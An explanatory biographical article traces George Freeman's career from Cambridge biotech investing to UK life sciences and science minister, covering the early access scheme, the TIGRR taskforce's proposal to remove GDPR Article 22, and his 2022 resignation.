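# George Freeman: from life sciences venture capital to UK science minister

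## What did George Freeman do before he became an MP?

George Freeman, born in 1967, is a British Conservative politician who has represented Mid Norfolk, a rural seat in the east of England, since May 2010. He was the UK's first Minister for Life Sciences and later served twice as science minister. Before entering Parliament, he spent about fifteen years in and around Cambridge, working for small companies and investors who hoped to turn university biology into medicines. That background helped him get his science jobs in government, though accounts of his earlier career differ.

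George Freeman's main posts are below. The ministerial dates come from UK Parliament, and the others come from the biography on his own website.

- 2011 to 2014: government adviser on life sciences
- July 2014 to July 2016: Minister for Life Sciences (Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State), shared between the health and business departments
- 2016 to 2017: chair of the Prime Minister's Policy Board, a group of MPs who advised on policy
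- July 2019 to February 2020: Minister of State, Department for Transport
- September 2021 to July 2022: science minister (Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State), Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy
- October 2022 to November 2023: science minister (Minister of State), in the same department until February 2023 and then in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

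The titles in brackets show Freeman's rank. UK ministers come in three ranks. A Secretary of State heads a department and normally sits in the Cabinet, a Minister of State is one step down, and a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State is at the bottom. Freeman has held only the lower two ranks. As science minister, he was a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State in 2021 and a Minister of State in 2023, with much the same brief.

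Most ministers are also MPs, and they remain MPs when they lose ministerial office. Each MP represents one constituency, an area whose voters elect a single member, and spends part of the week there. In *George Freeman*, a profile in The Independent (Pagano, 2014), Freeman described Fridays of two or three local visits and a two-hour "surgery", where constituents brought him their problems in slots of ten to fifteen minutes.

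Before he became an MP, Freeman worked in venture capital, in which investors put money into young companies in return for a share of ownership. They expect most of the companies to fail and a few to make enough to cover the losses, usually when a bigger firm buys them or they list on a stock exchange. They invest in stages, starting with a small "seed" sum to set the company up, then a first round of perhaps a few million pounds, and further rounds if the science holds up. A person can work in venture capital as a founder, an investor or a manager whom the investors hire. Much of the confusion about Freeman's record comes from mixing up these three roles.

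### Farming, councils and a year at Transmo

Freeman graduated from Cambridge with a geography degree in 1989 and went straight to work in Westminster as a parliamentary adviser for the National Farmers' Union, which represents farmers in England and Wales. He made the union's case to MPs and was also founding secretary of a Rural Economy Group of parliamentarians.

Freeman says he founded the Local Identity Agency in 1992, ran it, and sold it in 1996 to a company called Polecon Europe. The business had nothing to do with biology. By his account, it worked with councils around the UK that wanted more power to move out of London, and one of its projects dealt with rural regeneration in County Durham. He doesn't give the sale price or any figures for the agency's size.

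Freeman lists himself as managing director of Transmo Citycard from 1996 to 1997. Nodenza Venture Partners (2024), an investment firm, called him "Director & General Manager" of Transmo Ltd when announcing him as chair of its advisory board. Neither Freeman nor Nodenza explained what the company sold, who started it or what became of it. It is often listed among his biomedical ventures and may have been one, but nothing in either description suggests this.

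### Merlin

By the late 1990s Cambridge had a biotechnology cluster, with many small firms near the university drawing on the same laboratories, investors and managers. The government wanted more of this, and in 1998 it announced a £50 million fund to help universities commercialise their research, including £20 million from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity.

Merlin was one of the investors in this field. Chris Evans, founder of the biotechnology company Chiroscience, had set it up with Peter Keen, Chiroscience's former finance director, and John Morris. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology trade publication, Merlin Ventures would find a promising academic group, invest about £250,000 and write a business plan with the scientists. When the company was ready for its first funding round, a separate Merlin Fund, with its own scientific advisers, had the first option to invest. Three companies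 that began this way in 1997 raised £10.5 million from the fund: £5 million for ReNeuron (repair of nerve cells), £3 million for Eurogene (gene therapy for narrowed arteries) and £2.5 million for Microscience (vaccines and antibacterial drugs). Each sum was meant to last about two years, until the company's next milestone.

Evans warned in Times Higher Education's *Money man makes serial killings* that ninety per cent of those who approached venture capitalists got nothing. Those who did get seed money then struggled to fund their company's growth, because most schemes only supported start-ups. He put this funding gap at £1.5 billion for the UK alone in BioCentury's *Mind the £1.5 billion gap* (1999).

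Freeman says he was director of early-stage ventures at Merlin Biosciences from 1997 to 2001. Merlin Biosciences was formed only in 1999, when, as BioWorld reported, Merlin Ventures joined forces with a team from the Rothschild bank's bioscience unit. Freeman therefore presumably joined Merlin Ventures and stayed through the merger. The combined group had about 20 specialists, investments in more than 50 companies and £150 million under management. His title places him in seed investing, where Merlin's staff helped to create companies as well as fund them. His biography doesn't name the companies he handled. He left in 2001 to run a company that Merlin had backed. Merlin later became Excalibur Fund Managers, as Campos Seijo noted in an interview with Evans.

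### Amedis

Amedis Pharmaceuticals began as a software company. Drug chemists often have a hundred molecules that seem to work, but most will fail later because they are toxic or the gut does not absorb them. Amedis's program scanned the structures of known drug molecules for recurring features and used those features to describe each new molecule. It then ran the description through mathematical models to predict properties such as toxicity and absorption before anyone had done a laboratory test. Nuala Moran reported in BioWorld that the company's first funding round raised £4 million, half for the software and half for developing its own drugs.

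femtech.health's *William Bains*, a short profile, credits Bains, a scientist who had joined Merlin Ventures in 1996, with founding Amedis in 1999. Moran wrote that Amedis dated from April 2000, with seed money from Merlin and "the founders", and In Vivo's *Amedis Pharmaceuticals Ltd* gives the same month. Both dates could be right if Bains started work in 1999 and formally set up the company the next spring. None of these accounts names Freeman. He was at Merlin when it made the seed investment and could well have been involved, but that is a guess based on his job title.

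Freeman says he was chief executive of Amedis from 2001 to 2003. Those dates fit between Bob Scoffin, who held the post at the first funding round, and John Montana, who held it when the company was sold. In those years Amedis appointed Edwin Moses, a director of the drug discovery company Evotec OAI, as chairman (BioCentury's *Amedis board of directors update* (2002)) and Malcolm Hay as finance director (BioCentury's *Amedis management update* (2002)). It also agreed to work with another British firm, Argenta Discovery, on molecules that block protease enzymes, as possible treatments for cancer and infections (BioCentury's *Argenta, Amedis protease enzyme deal* (2002)).

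The Argenta deal suggests the company was moving from software towards making drugs. In January 2005, Outsourcing-Pharma's *Paradigm acquires Amedis to accelerate drug discovery* (2005) listed the assets Paradigm was acquiring as medicinal chemistry, a silicon chemistry platform and two drug programmes that had not yet reached human trials. The description no longer included the prediction software. Freeman was in charge for part of that change, but how much of it was his decision is unknown.

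Paradigm Therapeutics bought Amedis in January 2005, paying in its own shares, according to BioCentury's *Amedis, Paradigm Thera deal* (2005). Paradigm was a University of Cambridge spin-out that studied what individual genes do to find new drug targets. BioPharma-Reporter's *UK life sciences minister* gets the buyer and the year wrong when it describes Freeman as leading Amedis until "its acquisition by Takeda in 2004". Takeda, the Japanese drug company, acquired Amedis indirectly when it later bought Paradigm. BioWorld reported that purchase less than two years after Takeda and Paradigm signed a collaboration in mid-2005.

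Freeman had left by then. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Paradigm Therapeutics and Amedis merge, gain new financing* names Montana as the outgoing chief executive. It also shows how closely connected the people and investors were, since Moses already chaired both companies and Merlin was among the existing investors who put new money into the merged one. The merged company started with £11 million in cash, about half of it new. Nodenza describes Freeman's time at Amedis as "culminating in its sale to Paradigm", which overstates his part in the sale, judging by his own dates. Amedis was sold for shares and the same backers then put in more money, so the sale is not much evidence that anyone had made a large profit by 2005.

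### 4D Biomedical

4D Biomedical is the company most clearly Freeman's own. He says he founded it in 2003 and ran it until 2010, though Nodenza dates its start to 2004. It advised on translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments that doctors test and use on patients. This is difficult partly because a university has the biology, a hospital has the patients and their records, and a drug company has the money, so someone has to get them all to agree on a project. 4D sold help in reaching these agreements, along with analysis of the UK industry and practical help in planning and financing new companies.

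A joint report by 4D and PA Consulting, a large consultancy, gives an idea of what they had in mind. According to a summary published by Cambridge Network, a local business association, its examples included Salford, near Manchester, where the drug company GSK had used linked records from the hospital, family doctors and pharmacies to test treatments for lung disease and asthma under everyday conditions. 4D described itself as a consultancy, and nothing suggests that it developed drugs, though trade journalists have sometimes described it as a drug developer, as PMLive's *George Freeman is the UK's life sciences minister* did in calling it a "translational R&D biotech".

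It is unclear how 4D ended. Times Higher Education's *George Freeman replaces Amanda Solloway as UK science minister* (2021) reported that PA Consulting acquired it, but gave no date or price. 4D was still presenting itself as a separate company when the joint report came out, after Freeman had entered Parliament, so any takeover happened after his departure. Companies House's *4D PARTNERS LLP* lists Freeman and Caroline Lee as the two members of a partnership from June 2007, with Lee leaving that December. This partnership may be the legal entity behind the same business (Nodenza calls the firm "4D Biomedical LLP"), but the entry does not link the two.

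### Did he found and finance four start-ups?

Times Higher Education wrote in 2021 that Freeman had spent his Cambridge years "founding and financing four biomedical start-ups": Transmo Citycard, Merlin Biosciences, Amedis and 4D Biomedical. The claim that he founded them is mostly wrong. Evans, Keen and Morris founded Merlin, which was an investor rather than an ordinary start-up. Bains has the better claim to have founded Amedis, and Transmo's founder is unknown. The four names match the four jobs in Freeman's biography, where he lists himself as founder of only 4D. The jobs appear there under a general sentence about "founding and financing high-growth biomedical start-ups", and someone seems to have read them all as examples of companies he founded and financed.

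In 2014, Pagano gave larger figures of 15 start-ups set up and around £250 million raised. These could cover everything Freeman worked on at Merlin and 4D, and might be fair on that basis, but there is no list to check them against. The £250 million looks high. Merlin Biosciences managed £150 million in total in 1999, across more than 50 companies. Bains, who worked at Merlin and went on to found several more firms, claims a part in raising just over £60 million. Pagano's total is possible under a generous count that includes all the money other investors later put into companies Freeman had once helped.

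Freeman still had real experience of the sector. He had worked on the investor's side, run a company on investors' money, and then spent six or seven years persuading hospitals and drug companies to work together. That last job was the closest to what he later tried to do in government. In 2016, in the Institute for Government's *George Freeman*, he called his knowledge of the sector "invaluable" but said fast-moving business was poor training for "the juggernaut politics of Whitehall".

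### Stevenage, Mid Norfolk and the maiden speech

He first stood for Parliament while running 4D, contesting Stevenage at the May 2005 general election and losing. According to Better Science Better Health's *George Freeman*, a speaker's biography from his time as a minister, he lost narrowly, with one of the biggest swings of that election. The Conservatives then put him on their "A-list" of favoured candidates, from which David Cameron's new leadership wanted local associations in winnable seats to choose. The Mid Norfolk association selected him in October 2006.

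Boundary changes had redrawn the seat, and the sitting Conservative, Keith Simpson, moved next door to Broadland. Freeman campaigned as an outsider to politics, a year after the scandal over MPs' expenses. In a declaration of interests published that April, George Freeman (2010) called himself a "42 year old local businessman". He also said that he held a few advisory roles in food, farming and science, and intended to keep a similar level of them if he won. He won on 6 May with a majority of about 14,000.

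In his maiden speech, given on 7 July 2010 in a debate on jobs and unemployment, Freeman (2010) told the Commons that he had come to politics "after a 15-year career in creating new technology businesses" and hoped to put that experience to use. Mid Norfolk lies between Norwich and Cambridge, which he described as world centres of research in food, biomedicine and clean technology. He thought that some of the companies growing out of that research could settle in villages and market towns that were losing their shops and pubs. He pointed to the John Innes Centre, a plant science institute, and to Liftshare, a car-sharing company that had started in a former turkey shed.

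He said local leadership and new ways of investing in infrastructure had to come first. By infrastructure he meant the A11 road, rural broadband and the railways. In the same speech he attacked "dependence on the Whitehall handout" as a failed model. These positions are somewhat at odds, since Whitehall has usually provided Norfolk's roads and railways. For much of the rest of the speech he complained about distant government and praised the small and the local, as the Local Identity Agency might have done, but he did not mention the NHS.

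He finished by describing a school trip to the Commons at age 12, when he was, in his words, the child of a "broken and at that time unhappy home". He saw the worn edges of the Dispatch Box, where ministers answer questions, and took comfort in the idea that the country had a place to deal with people's problems, whoever they were.

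## What did he do in life sciences policy and at Number 10, from 2010 to 2019?

As a new backbencher, Freeman took on two minor jobs that kept him close to science policy. He became Parliamentary Private Secretary to Greg Barker, the climate change minister, serving as an unpaid link between Barker and other MPs. He was also elected chair of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Science and Technology in Agriculture, one of many informal groups through which MPs and peers follow a subject.

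In January 2011 Freeman spoke in a debate on biotechnology and food security, and the full speech is in his *Britain must put agricultural biotechnology at the heart of growth strategy* (2011). He described a blight-resistant potato at the John Innes Centre that farmers could grow without the usual 14 applications of pesticide, and complained that a "hysterical anti-science lobby" got too much air time. He thought people would accept such crops once they saw the benefits and trusted the regulator. He also declared that he advised a seed company, Elsoms, and the Norwich Research Park, and held small stakes in several companies.

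### The 2011 and 2013 strategies

The government made him its adviser on life sciences in July 2011. That December it published the Office for Life Sciences' *Strategy for UK Life Sciences*, which committed £310 million. Of this, £180 million was for a three-year Biomedical Catalyst Fund to help companies and university teams through the "valley of death", the investors' term for the period when a young company is spending heavily on research and has nothing to sell. Chris Evans had complained about much the same funding gap in the 1990s, when Freeman worked for Merlin.

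The other £130 million was for stratified medicine, in which researchers sort patients with the same broad disease into groups by their genes or symptoms and look for a treatment that suits each group. Ministers also promised that the MHRA, which licenses medicines, would consult on an early access scheme. They proposed letting approved researchers use NHS patient data unless the patient opted out.

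According to his official biography, *George Freeman MP*, he co-ordinated this strategy. He was certainly involved, since his name is first on the list of a policy working group of about 30 people. But four other people wrote the document, and two ministers, Andrew Lansley and David Willetts, were accountable for carrying it out. Freeman has since said that he "championed" the Catalyst fund, which seems a fair description of an adviser's role.

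His biography also credits him with co-ordinating the UK government's *A UK Strategy for Agricultural Technologies* (2013). The strategy had £160 million in funding: £70 million for an Agri-Tech Catalyst, to take ideas from the laboratory to the market, and £90 million over five years for new innovation centres. His formal role was smaller, as one of 17 members of the council that oversaw the strategy. Its three co-chairs were Willetts, a director of Sainsbury's and the farming department's science minister. Some of the money reached companies while Freeman was a minister. AgFunderNews' *Five Minutes with UK Minister for Life Sciences on £160m Agri-Tech Strategy* put one set of Catalyst awards at £17.8 million. He also became one of the Prime Minister's trade envoys in 2013.

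### A minister in two departments

On 15 July 2014 David Cameron made Freeman the first Minister for Life Sciences. Freeman worked in both the Department of Health, which was responsible for the NHS, and the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, which dealt with life sciences companies. That December he said part of his mission was not to be the last life sciences minister, according to the Society of Biology's *Life Sciences Minister on personalised medicine mission* (2014).

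The dual post suited the problem he wanted to solve. A company can spend 15 years and more than $1 billion developing a medicine and get good results in trials. It must then wait for the MHRA or its European counterpart to license the drug, for NICE to decide whether it is worth the cost, and for hospitals and doctors to start using it. The business department wanted companies to invest in Britain, but the delays were mostly on the health side. Freeman told PMLive that the arrangement was "just not sustainable".

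He thought part of the answer lay in how companies designed drugs. He argued that many drugs failed in late trials because companies were looking for one drug and dose that would work for everybody. With genetic information and patient records, they could pick out the people most likely to benefit and run quicker trials. He expected the savings to bring prices down. He later argued in *Leading the next wave of life-science innovation will bolster the NHS* that the NHS could also ask for discounts in return for helping companies discover and test drugs.

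The weak point is price. A company with a patent can charge what the buyer will pay, however little it spent on trials. A drug for a narrow group of patients also has fewer buyers to cover its costs. Discounts in return for access to NHS patients and data are a better idea, since the NHS would at least have something to bargain with.

The drug companies' trade body, the ABPI, wanted him to reform NICE. He declined, and said he would rather get the MHRA, NICE and the companies to work together.

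In the same interview he rejected the idea that Britain was suffering a scientific "brain drain" after a run of job losses, including Pfizer's withdrawal from its research site at Sandwich in 2011. He said that early-stage investment in UK life sciences was around £60 million in 2013 and over £700 million in the first half of 2014. The two figures almost certainly count different things, since they would otherwise mean that the rate of investment had risen more than twentyfold within a year. The second probably includes stock market flotations, such as that of Circassia, an Oxford allergy company that raised £200 million in March 2014. He gave no source for either figure, and they are poor evidence that government policy was working.

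### Early access, step by step

Freeman's main answer to the delays was the Early Access to Medicines Scheme (EAMS). The government launched it in April 2014, three months before he became a minister, though PMLive credited him with setting it up. He has a better claim to credit for his work on the 2011 strategy, which contained the original proposal.

The scheme is for people with life-threatening or seriously debilitating conditions who have no good treatment. A medicine goes through it as follows.

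1. The company shows the MHRA its early clinical data. If the MHRA is satisfied, it designates the product a "promising innovative medicine". Patients don't get the drug at this point, but the company has a signal that it is on the right track, which may help it to raise money.
2. The company comes back with more data, and the MHRA gives a scientific opinion on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If the opinion is positive, doctors can offer the medicine before it has a licence.
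3. The company applies for a full licence. NICE starts its own appraisal in the meantime, and can look at data from the early patients. If NICE approves, the NHS is meant to adopt the medicine within 30 days, or 90 days if it is not a specialised one, according to the *Schematic Overview of the Early Access to Medicines Scheme (EAMS)*.

In 2011 ministers had proposed that the NHS would pay companies during the early access period, at a price that allowed for the uncertainty. Under the actual scheme, the company supplies the drug free and bears all the costs, as *Early access programs for medicines* explains. This is cheaper for the NHS but much less useful to small companies short of cash, the kind ministers had been concerned about in the 2011 strategy. Citeline's *U.K. Early Access Scheme Now Open To All Comers* warned early on that the long and expensive application might put small firms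 off.

The first product to pass step one, in September 2014, did come from a fairly small company, the American firm Northwest Biotherapeutics. DCVax-L is a treatment for malignant glioma, a group of brain cancers that includes glioblastoma, the most severe form. Technicians make it for each patient from their own immune cells and tumour material, to prompt the immune system to attack the cancer. In the government's press release, *First UK 'Promising Innovative Medicine' designation awarded*, Freeman called the designation "the first crucial step in accelerating access to new medicines". Linda Powers, the company's chief executive, thanked him and the MHRA for "spearheading" the scheme.

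Progress after that was very slow. There is no sign that DCVax-L reached step two. NICE's records show that ministers referred the product for appraisal in July 2016 and that the appraisal is still in progress. The company applied for a licence only in December 2023, according to 1stOncology's *Northwest Biotherapeutics Announces that a Marketing Authorization Application has been Submitted* (2023). In March 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament that the MHRA was still assessing the application, according to Parallel Parliament's *Glioblastoma* (2026). In October 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant agreed to collect and process patients' cells for the product, starting in Leeds and Oxford, according to Pinching's *NHS Blood and Transplant partners with Northwest Biotherapeutics* (2026).

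Most of this delay came before the licence application, so it would be unfair to blame the regulator or Freeman for it. The evidence for the treatment is also hard to judge, and a designation based on early data can't settle whether it works. Targeted Oncology's *Reanalysis of Glioblastoma Vaccine Trial Suggests Larger Survival Benefit* (2026) reported that patients given DCVax-L lived a median of 3.4 to 6.3 months longer than similar patients in three other trials. But the patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

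### Who used the scheme

Other medicines did better. Pink Sheet's *Almost 3,000 Patients Treated Under UK’s Early Access To Medicines Scheme* based its total on freedom of information requests. Remap Consulting, which advises drug companies, counted 152 applications for the "promising" designation from 2014 to 2022, or about 17 a year. That is well above the two to eight qualifying drugs a year people initially expected, though many applications go no further.

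*The UK early access to medicines scheme*, a study of uptake and reimbursement, found that fewer than half of the designated medicines went on to get a scientific opinion. It suggests that paperwork, evidence requirements and worries about legal liability put companies off. Medicines that entered the scheme got licensing and funding decisions faster than others, and those decisions were more often favourable. The scheme itself may have had little to do with this, because the MHRA picks medicines that already look promising.

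One attraction of early access was that doctors would learn how a drug worked in ordinary patients and NICE could use what they learned. This has mostly not happened. In the study, fewer than half of the later NICE appraisals mentioned the scheme, and only 18 per cent included figures from it.

In 2014 Freeman also wanted the MHRA and NICE to work together to shorten the whole process. More than a decade later, the two bodies were still arranging this and had until April 2026 to launch a joint process, which the government hoped would save three to six months (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*).

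### Accelerated access

Early access mainly deals with the wait before a drug is licensed. In November 2014 Freeman announced a wider review of what happens afterwards, covering devices, diagnostic tests and digital products as well as drugs. The review became the Accelerated Access Review, led by Sir Hugh Taylor, a former head of the civil service at the Department of Health.

Taylor's final report came out in October 2016, three months after Freeman left the post. It proposed that the MHRA, NICE and the NHS together choose a few especially promising products each year. They would agree early with each company on what evidence it needed to collect, NICE would appraise the product sooner, and the NHS would negotiate a price and prepare hospitals to use it. The government accepted the broad idea in November 2017 and set up the Accelerated Access Collaborative to run the scheme.

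In May 2016, before Taylor had finished, Freeman told MPs about "the accelerated access reforms that I am putting in place" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2016). He was answering Mark Durkan, a Northern Irish MP who feared that changes to the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate NHS budget for cancer medicines, would hurt people with rare cancers. Freeman said that the revised fund and his reforms would together speed up the use of drugs for these patients.

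On the same day another MP, Cheryl Gillan, asked him about Translarna, a drug for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. NICE had recommended it on 15 April, then announced on 4 May that it needed more time to reach an agreement with NHS England. The boys could have the drug only while they could still walk, and one of them was Gillan's constituent. Freeman replied that he was "actively doing everything" he could and pointed to the negotiations between NICE, NHS England and the company.

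It was a fair answer, but it shows the limits of his job. He has since said he was responsible for an £18 billion portfolio that included NICE and the MHRA. But he could not tell NICE what to recommend or the MHRA what to license, and few people would want a minister to have that power. He could change the process, announce funding and press both bodies to work faster.

### Genomes and patient records

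The 100,000 Genomes Project also began before he was a minister. Cameron announced it in December 2012, and the following year the health department set up a company, Genomics England, to run it. The project aimed to read the complete DNA of NHS patients with cancer or rare diseases, and of some of their relatives, so that doctors could diagnose more patients and researchers could study the results. Freeman oversaw it while hospitals were starting to recruit patients in large numbers, and he told MPs in 2016 that there were 13 centres for this work. The project reached its target in December 2018.

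He was also in charge of NHS data and digital records, and seems to have enjoyed this part of the job most. In a debate in April 2016 he recalled a photograph outside his office of an air ambulance paramedic holding a pad of paper and a biro. After he said in a speech that he would want the paramedic coming for him to have an iPad, somebody took the picture down within days. When MPs raised the public's unease about sharing medical records, Freeman agreed that trust had to come first, but said that a campaign to stop any use of data would "profoundly betray" patients who wanted their experience to help others.

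In 2015 Freeman asked the MHRA to set up an inquiry into whether hormone pregnancy tests had caused disabilities in children. In April 2016 he announced a working party on brain tumour research after a crowded debate.

By then the referendum on EU membership was approaching. In 2014 he had written a report warning that European rules could put Britain in the "global slow lane" in biotechnology. Yet he told Bates (2016) that he wanted to stay in, because the single market was "a phenomenal opportunity" for new kinds of medicine and Britain could reform the rules from inside. After the vote to leave, Theresa May became Prime Minister and moved him to Number 10. Medtech Insight's *George Freeman Departure Leaves UK Life Sciences Holding Its Breath* reported that the industry hoped she would name a successor quickly. Nicola Blackwood took over the brief.

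### The Policy Board

From July 2016 Freeman chaired Prime Minister Theresa May's Policy Board. He had easier access to her than most junior ministers did, and he could take an interest in any subject. But the board had no budget and could not give orders to departments. It gave advice that May could use or ignore, so it is hard to trace any particular policy to him.

The job also involved defending the government in public. A tribunal had ruled that people who found it hard to leave the house because of extreme anxiety should have the same status as partially sighted people when claiming a disability benefit. The government wanted to reverse the ruling, and in February 2017 Freeman defended this by saying that the money should go to "really disabled" people. Many people remember this period for that remark.

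Opposition MPs, the disability charity Scope and the Equality and Human Rights Commission criticised him. Freeman said he regretted it if his comment had "inadvertently caused any offence which was not intended". He added that he did not "need any lectures on the damage anxiety does", having suffered from anxiety and depression as a child. He apologised for the offence but did not withdraw his support for the policy. In December 2017 the High Court found that the government's new rules unlawfully discriminated against people with mental health problems, and ministers dropped them.

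He had left Number 10 by then. He resigned as chair of the policy board in November 2017, after the Conservatives lost their majority in the June election. His *About George* says he wanted to concentrate on "Conservative Renewal". (It also dates his time at the board to 2016-18, though he left in 2017.) He warned that the party must not let "nostalgia, hard Brexit, public sector austerity and lazy privilege" define it. May was responsible for at least two of these, so he could hardly have kept making that case as her adviser.

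### A festival and a book

Freeman chaired the Conservative Policy Forum, which collects party members' ideas on policy, and still held that post in late 2019. He also founded the Big Tent Ideas Festival in 2017, after Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, drew a large young crowd at the Glastonbury music festival. Freeman called his event a "Tory Glastonbury". The next year he opened it to other parties, saying the traditional party conference was "as dead as a dodo" for people under 40.

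In September 2018 he said that May should step down once Parliament had approved a deal for leaving the EU. He offered to stand for the leadership if colleagues wanted him, but soon ruled himself out.

In 2019 Freeman edited *Britain Beyond Brexit*, a collection of essays by Conservative MPs, for the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank. The contributors included both Leave and Remain voters, and the book was mostly about what the party should do at home after Brexit. Freeman had changed his tone since 2016. In November 2018 he had written an article for Politico titled "Brexit is an electrifying moment for renewing the NHS".

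He argued on the book's website that Britain would not become an "Innovation Nation" until its public services became innovative too. He wanted the state to be an early customer for new technology and entrepreneurs to feel at home in Whitehall. In one example he has given, an NHS trust (the body that runs a group of hospitals) would get extra money for reducing its forecast number of late-stage diabetes and dementia cases. The trust would then have a reason to seek out the best digital health companies, and could spend the extra money on patients.

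The idea is attractive and close to what he had tried to arrange at 4D Biomedical, but it needs a forecast that both sides accept. Dementia takes decades to develop, so a trust would have to pay for the technology now and wait a long time to find out whether it had earned the reward.

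## What did he do as transport minister and science minister, from 2019 to 2023?

Boris Johnson, the new Prime Minister, made Freeman a Minister of State at the Department for Transport on 26 July 2019. It was his first job at the middle ministerial rank. He describes himself as the first minister for the "Decarbonisation and Digitalisation of Transport", and says he secured the OxCam rail link, a planned line between Oxford and Cambridge that he had wanted for years. He left the government in the reshuffle of 13 February 2020, after less than seven months in the post, so at most he helped to get a decision on the line.

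### The taskforce on regulation

A year later Johnson asked three Conservative MPs, Sir Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and Freeman, how Britain could use its freedom to write its own rules after leaving the EU. Duncan Smith, a former party leader, chaired their Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, or TIGRR, which consulted about 125 experts and reported in June 2021 with around 100 recommendations. Freeman's website calls him the report's author and leaves out the other two. He may well have led on clinical trials, digital health and crop genetics, which he had worked on for years.

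The three MPs argued that the EU tries to write a detailed rule for every situation in advance, and that such rules are slow to change when technology changes. They preferred the approach of English common law, which develops as courts decide individual cases. Parliament would set broad limits, regulators would write simpler rules within them, and stronger select committees would monitor the regulators.

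They also thought that the EU's "precautionary principle" was too cautious and had stifled inventions. They wanted a "proportionality principle" instead, which would match rules to the size of both the risk and the organisation, so a community group would have lighter duties than a FTSE 100 company. They wanted to bring back "one in, two out", a policy from the early 2010s that made departments offset the cost of each new regulation by cutting twice that cost from existing ones.

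Marshall complained in *Brexit may provide regulatory opportunities, but ministers can’t ignore the costs*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the taskforce had not acknowledged the trade-offs. One trade-off is that a British company that sells in Europe still has to meet European rules, so separate British rules can mean more work. Case law also has a drawback for the small firms the taskforce wanted to help, because they may not learn what a loose rule means until somebody has gone to court.

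The taskforce modelled its proposals for clinical trials on RECOVERY, an Oxford University trial that tested existing drugs on Covid patients across the NHS. The trial recruited more than 36,000 people and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the severely ill. The three MPs wanted ordinary trials to recruit their first patient within 60 days. Approval would take 15 days for a simple trial and 30 for a complex one. Patients would be available for research unless they opted out, much as ministers had proposed for NHS data in 2011.

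RECOVERY's success was hard to repeat because hospitals had been full of people with the same disease and, as the taskforce noted, the usual data protection procedures had to be suspended for the trial. Two years later the drug company Novartis halted a major British trial of a cholesterol drug. Church reported in *The George Freeman interview* that Martin Landray, one of the Oxford professors behind RECOVERY, called this "not a great advert for the UK's life sciences ambitions".

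### Automated decisions

The taskforce also wanted to replace the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that Britain had kept. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. For instance, if a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant can ask for a person to look at the case.

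The three MPs recommended removing Article 22. They argued that companies automating routine decisions have to keep a manual process for everyone who objects, which makes AI costly and impractical to use. They also argued that human review doesn't guarantee a good result, because the reviewer may approve a wrong or biased output, and that the law often rules out systems that decide better than people do. They wanted the legal test to be whether an automated decision served a legitimate or public interest. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would issue guidance on fairness, accountability and transparency.

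In case this was "too radical", they suggested reforming the GDPR to permit automated decisions and drop human review. Companies would only have to give a basic explanation of how a decision was made. This doesn't seem like much of a compromise, since human review is the main protection the article gives people.

Elizabeth Denham called the proposals a "step backwards" in her final speech as Information Commissioner, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Her office said that simply removing the right was not in people's interests and would probably reduce their trust in AI. It suggested that ministers consider extending Article 22 instead.

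Denham had the better argument. The taskforce was right that a human reviewer can approve a bad decision without proper scrutiny, but that is a reason to improve the review. Somebody wrongly refused a loan by a computer needs a person to complain to, and under a "legitimate interest" test the company would be the first to judge whether its own system was fair.

Lord Frost, a Cabinet Office minister, replied for the government on 16 September 2021. He wrote that the report had "catalysed activity across government" and that ministers were consulting on its proposed framework (Frost, 2021, *Letter from Lord Frost to Sir Iain Duncan Smith*). Freeman rejoined the government the next day.

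### First term as science minister

On 17 September 2021 he became Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State at the business department, BEIS, one rank below his transport job. His brief was still large, covering research funding, space, nuclear fusion, life sciences, intellectual property and a share of AI. But science ministers had lost the right to attend Cabinet in 2020, and Times Higher Education noted a perception that the junior rank had limited the influence of his predecessor, Amanda Solloway.

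The government had promised to raise public spending on research and development to £22 billion a year by 2024-25. Many people in universities doubted it would happen. Ministers had already cut research projects funded from the overseas aid budget, and universities had had to lobby for an extra £250 million towards the cost of European research. By the time Freeman left office in 2023, the government had delayed the target to 2026-27, and high inflation had reduced what £22 billion would buy. Freeman argued for the target in public, but as a junior minister he did not control Treasury spending.

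His most urgent problem was Horizon Europe, the EU's €95 billion research programme, which runs until 2027. Scientists compete for its grants and form teams across borders, and countries outside the EU can join by paying in. Britain and the EU had agreed terms for Britain to join after Brexit, but the EU delayed putting them into effect because of a dispute over the Northern Ireland protocol, the part of the Brexit agreement that dealt with trade there.

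Freeman pushed ahead with a British alternative, then known as "Plan B". On a visit to Brussels in mid-2022, he said Britain would start it if the two sides had not settled the matter by the autumn, according to Science|Business' *UK position on Horizon Europe up in the air* (2022). Chemistry World's *George Freeman’s offer to continue in role over summer rejected* mentioned reports that he was still struggling to win support for the plan inside the government.

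### The first resignation

Freeman resigned on 7 July 2022, in the wave of departures that forced Johnson to announce his own. In his letter, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Donelan and Freeman in final flood of departures as Johnson quits* (2022), he wrote that he had tried to give Johnson the benefit of the doubt over "Partygate", the gatherings in Downing Street that broke lockdown rules. But he now accused Johnson of lacking candour with Parliament, being willing to ask ministers to mislead it, and removing "key pillars of the ministerial code". He also objected to Johnson's handling of the appointment of a deputy chief whip who, Freeman wrote, had a history of sexual abuse allegations that Johnson knew about.

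He also gave a reason from his own work, writing that the disorder in Number 10 was undermining Britain's negotiations abroad, "nowhere more than" in science. He meant the talks on Horizon, the Copernicus satellite programme and Euratom, the European nuclear research scheme.

The next day Freeman offered to come back. Johnson was staying on until the party chose a new leader, and Freeman said he was "happy to return to work" over the summer because science needed a minister. Number 10 turned him down and left the post empty for a time. The offer was awkward because he had just called Johnson's leadership a constitutional crisis, but he had a point about the empty post. Susie Rabin of the Royal Society of Biology said the science brief had already changed hands seven times in seven years.

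### Pioneer and the Horizon agreement

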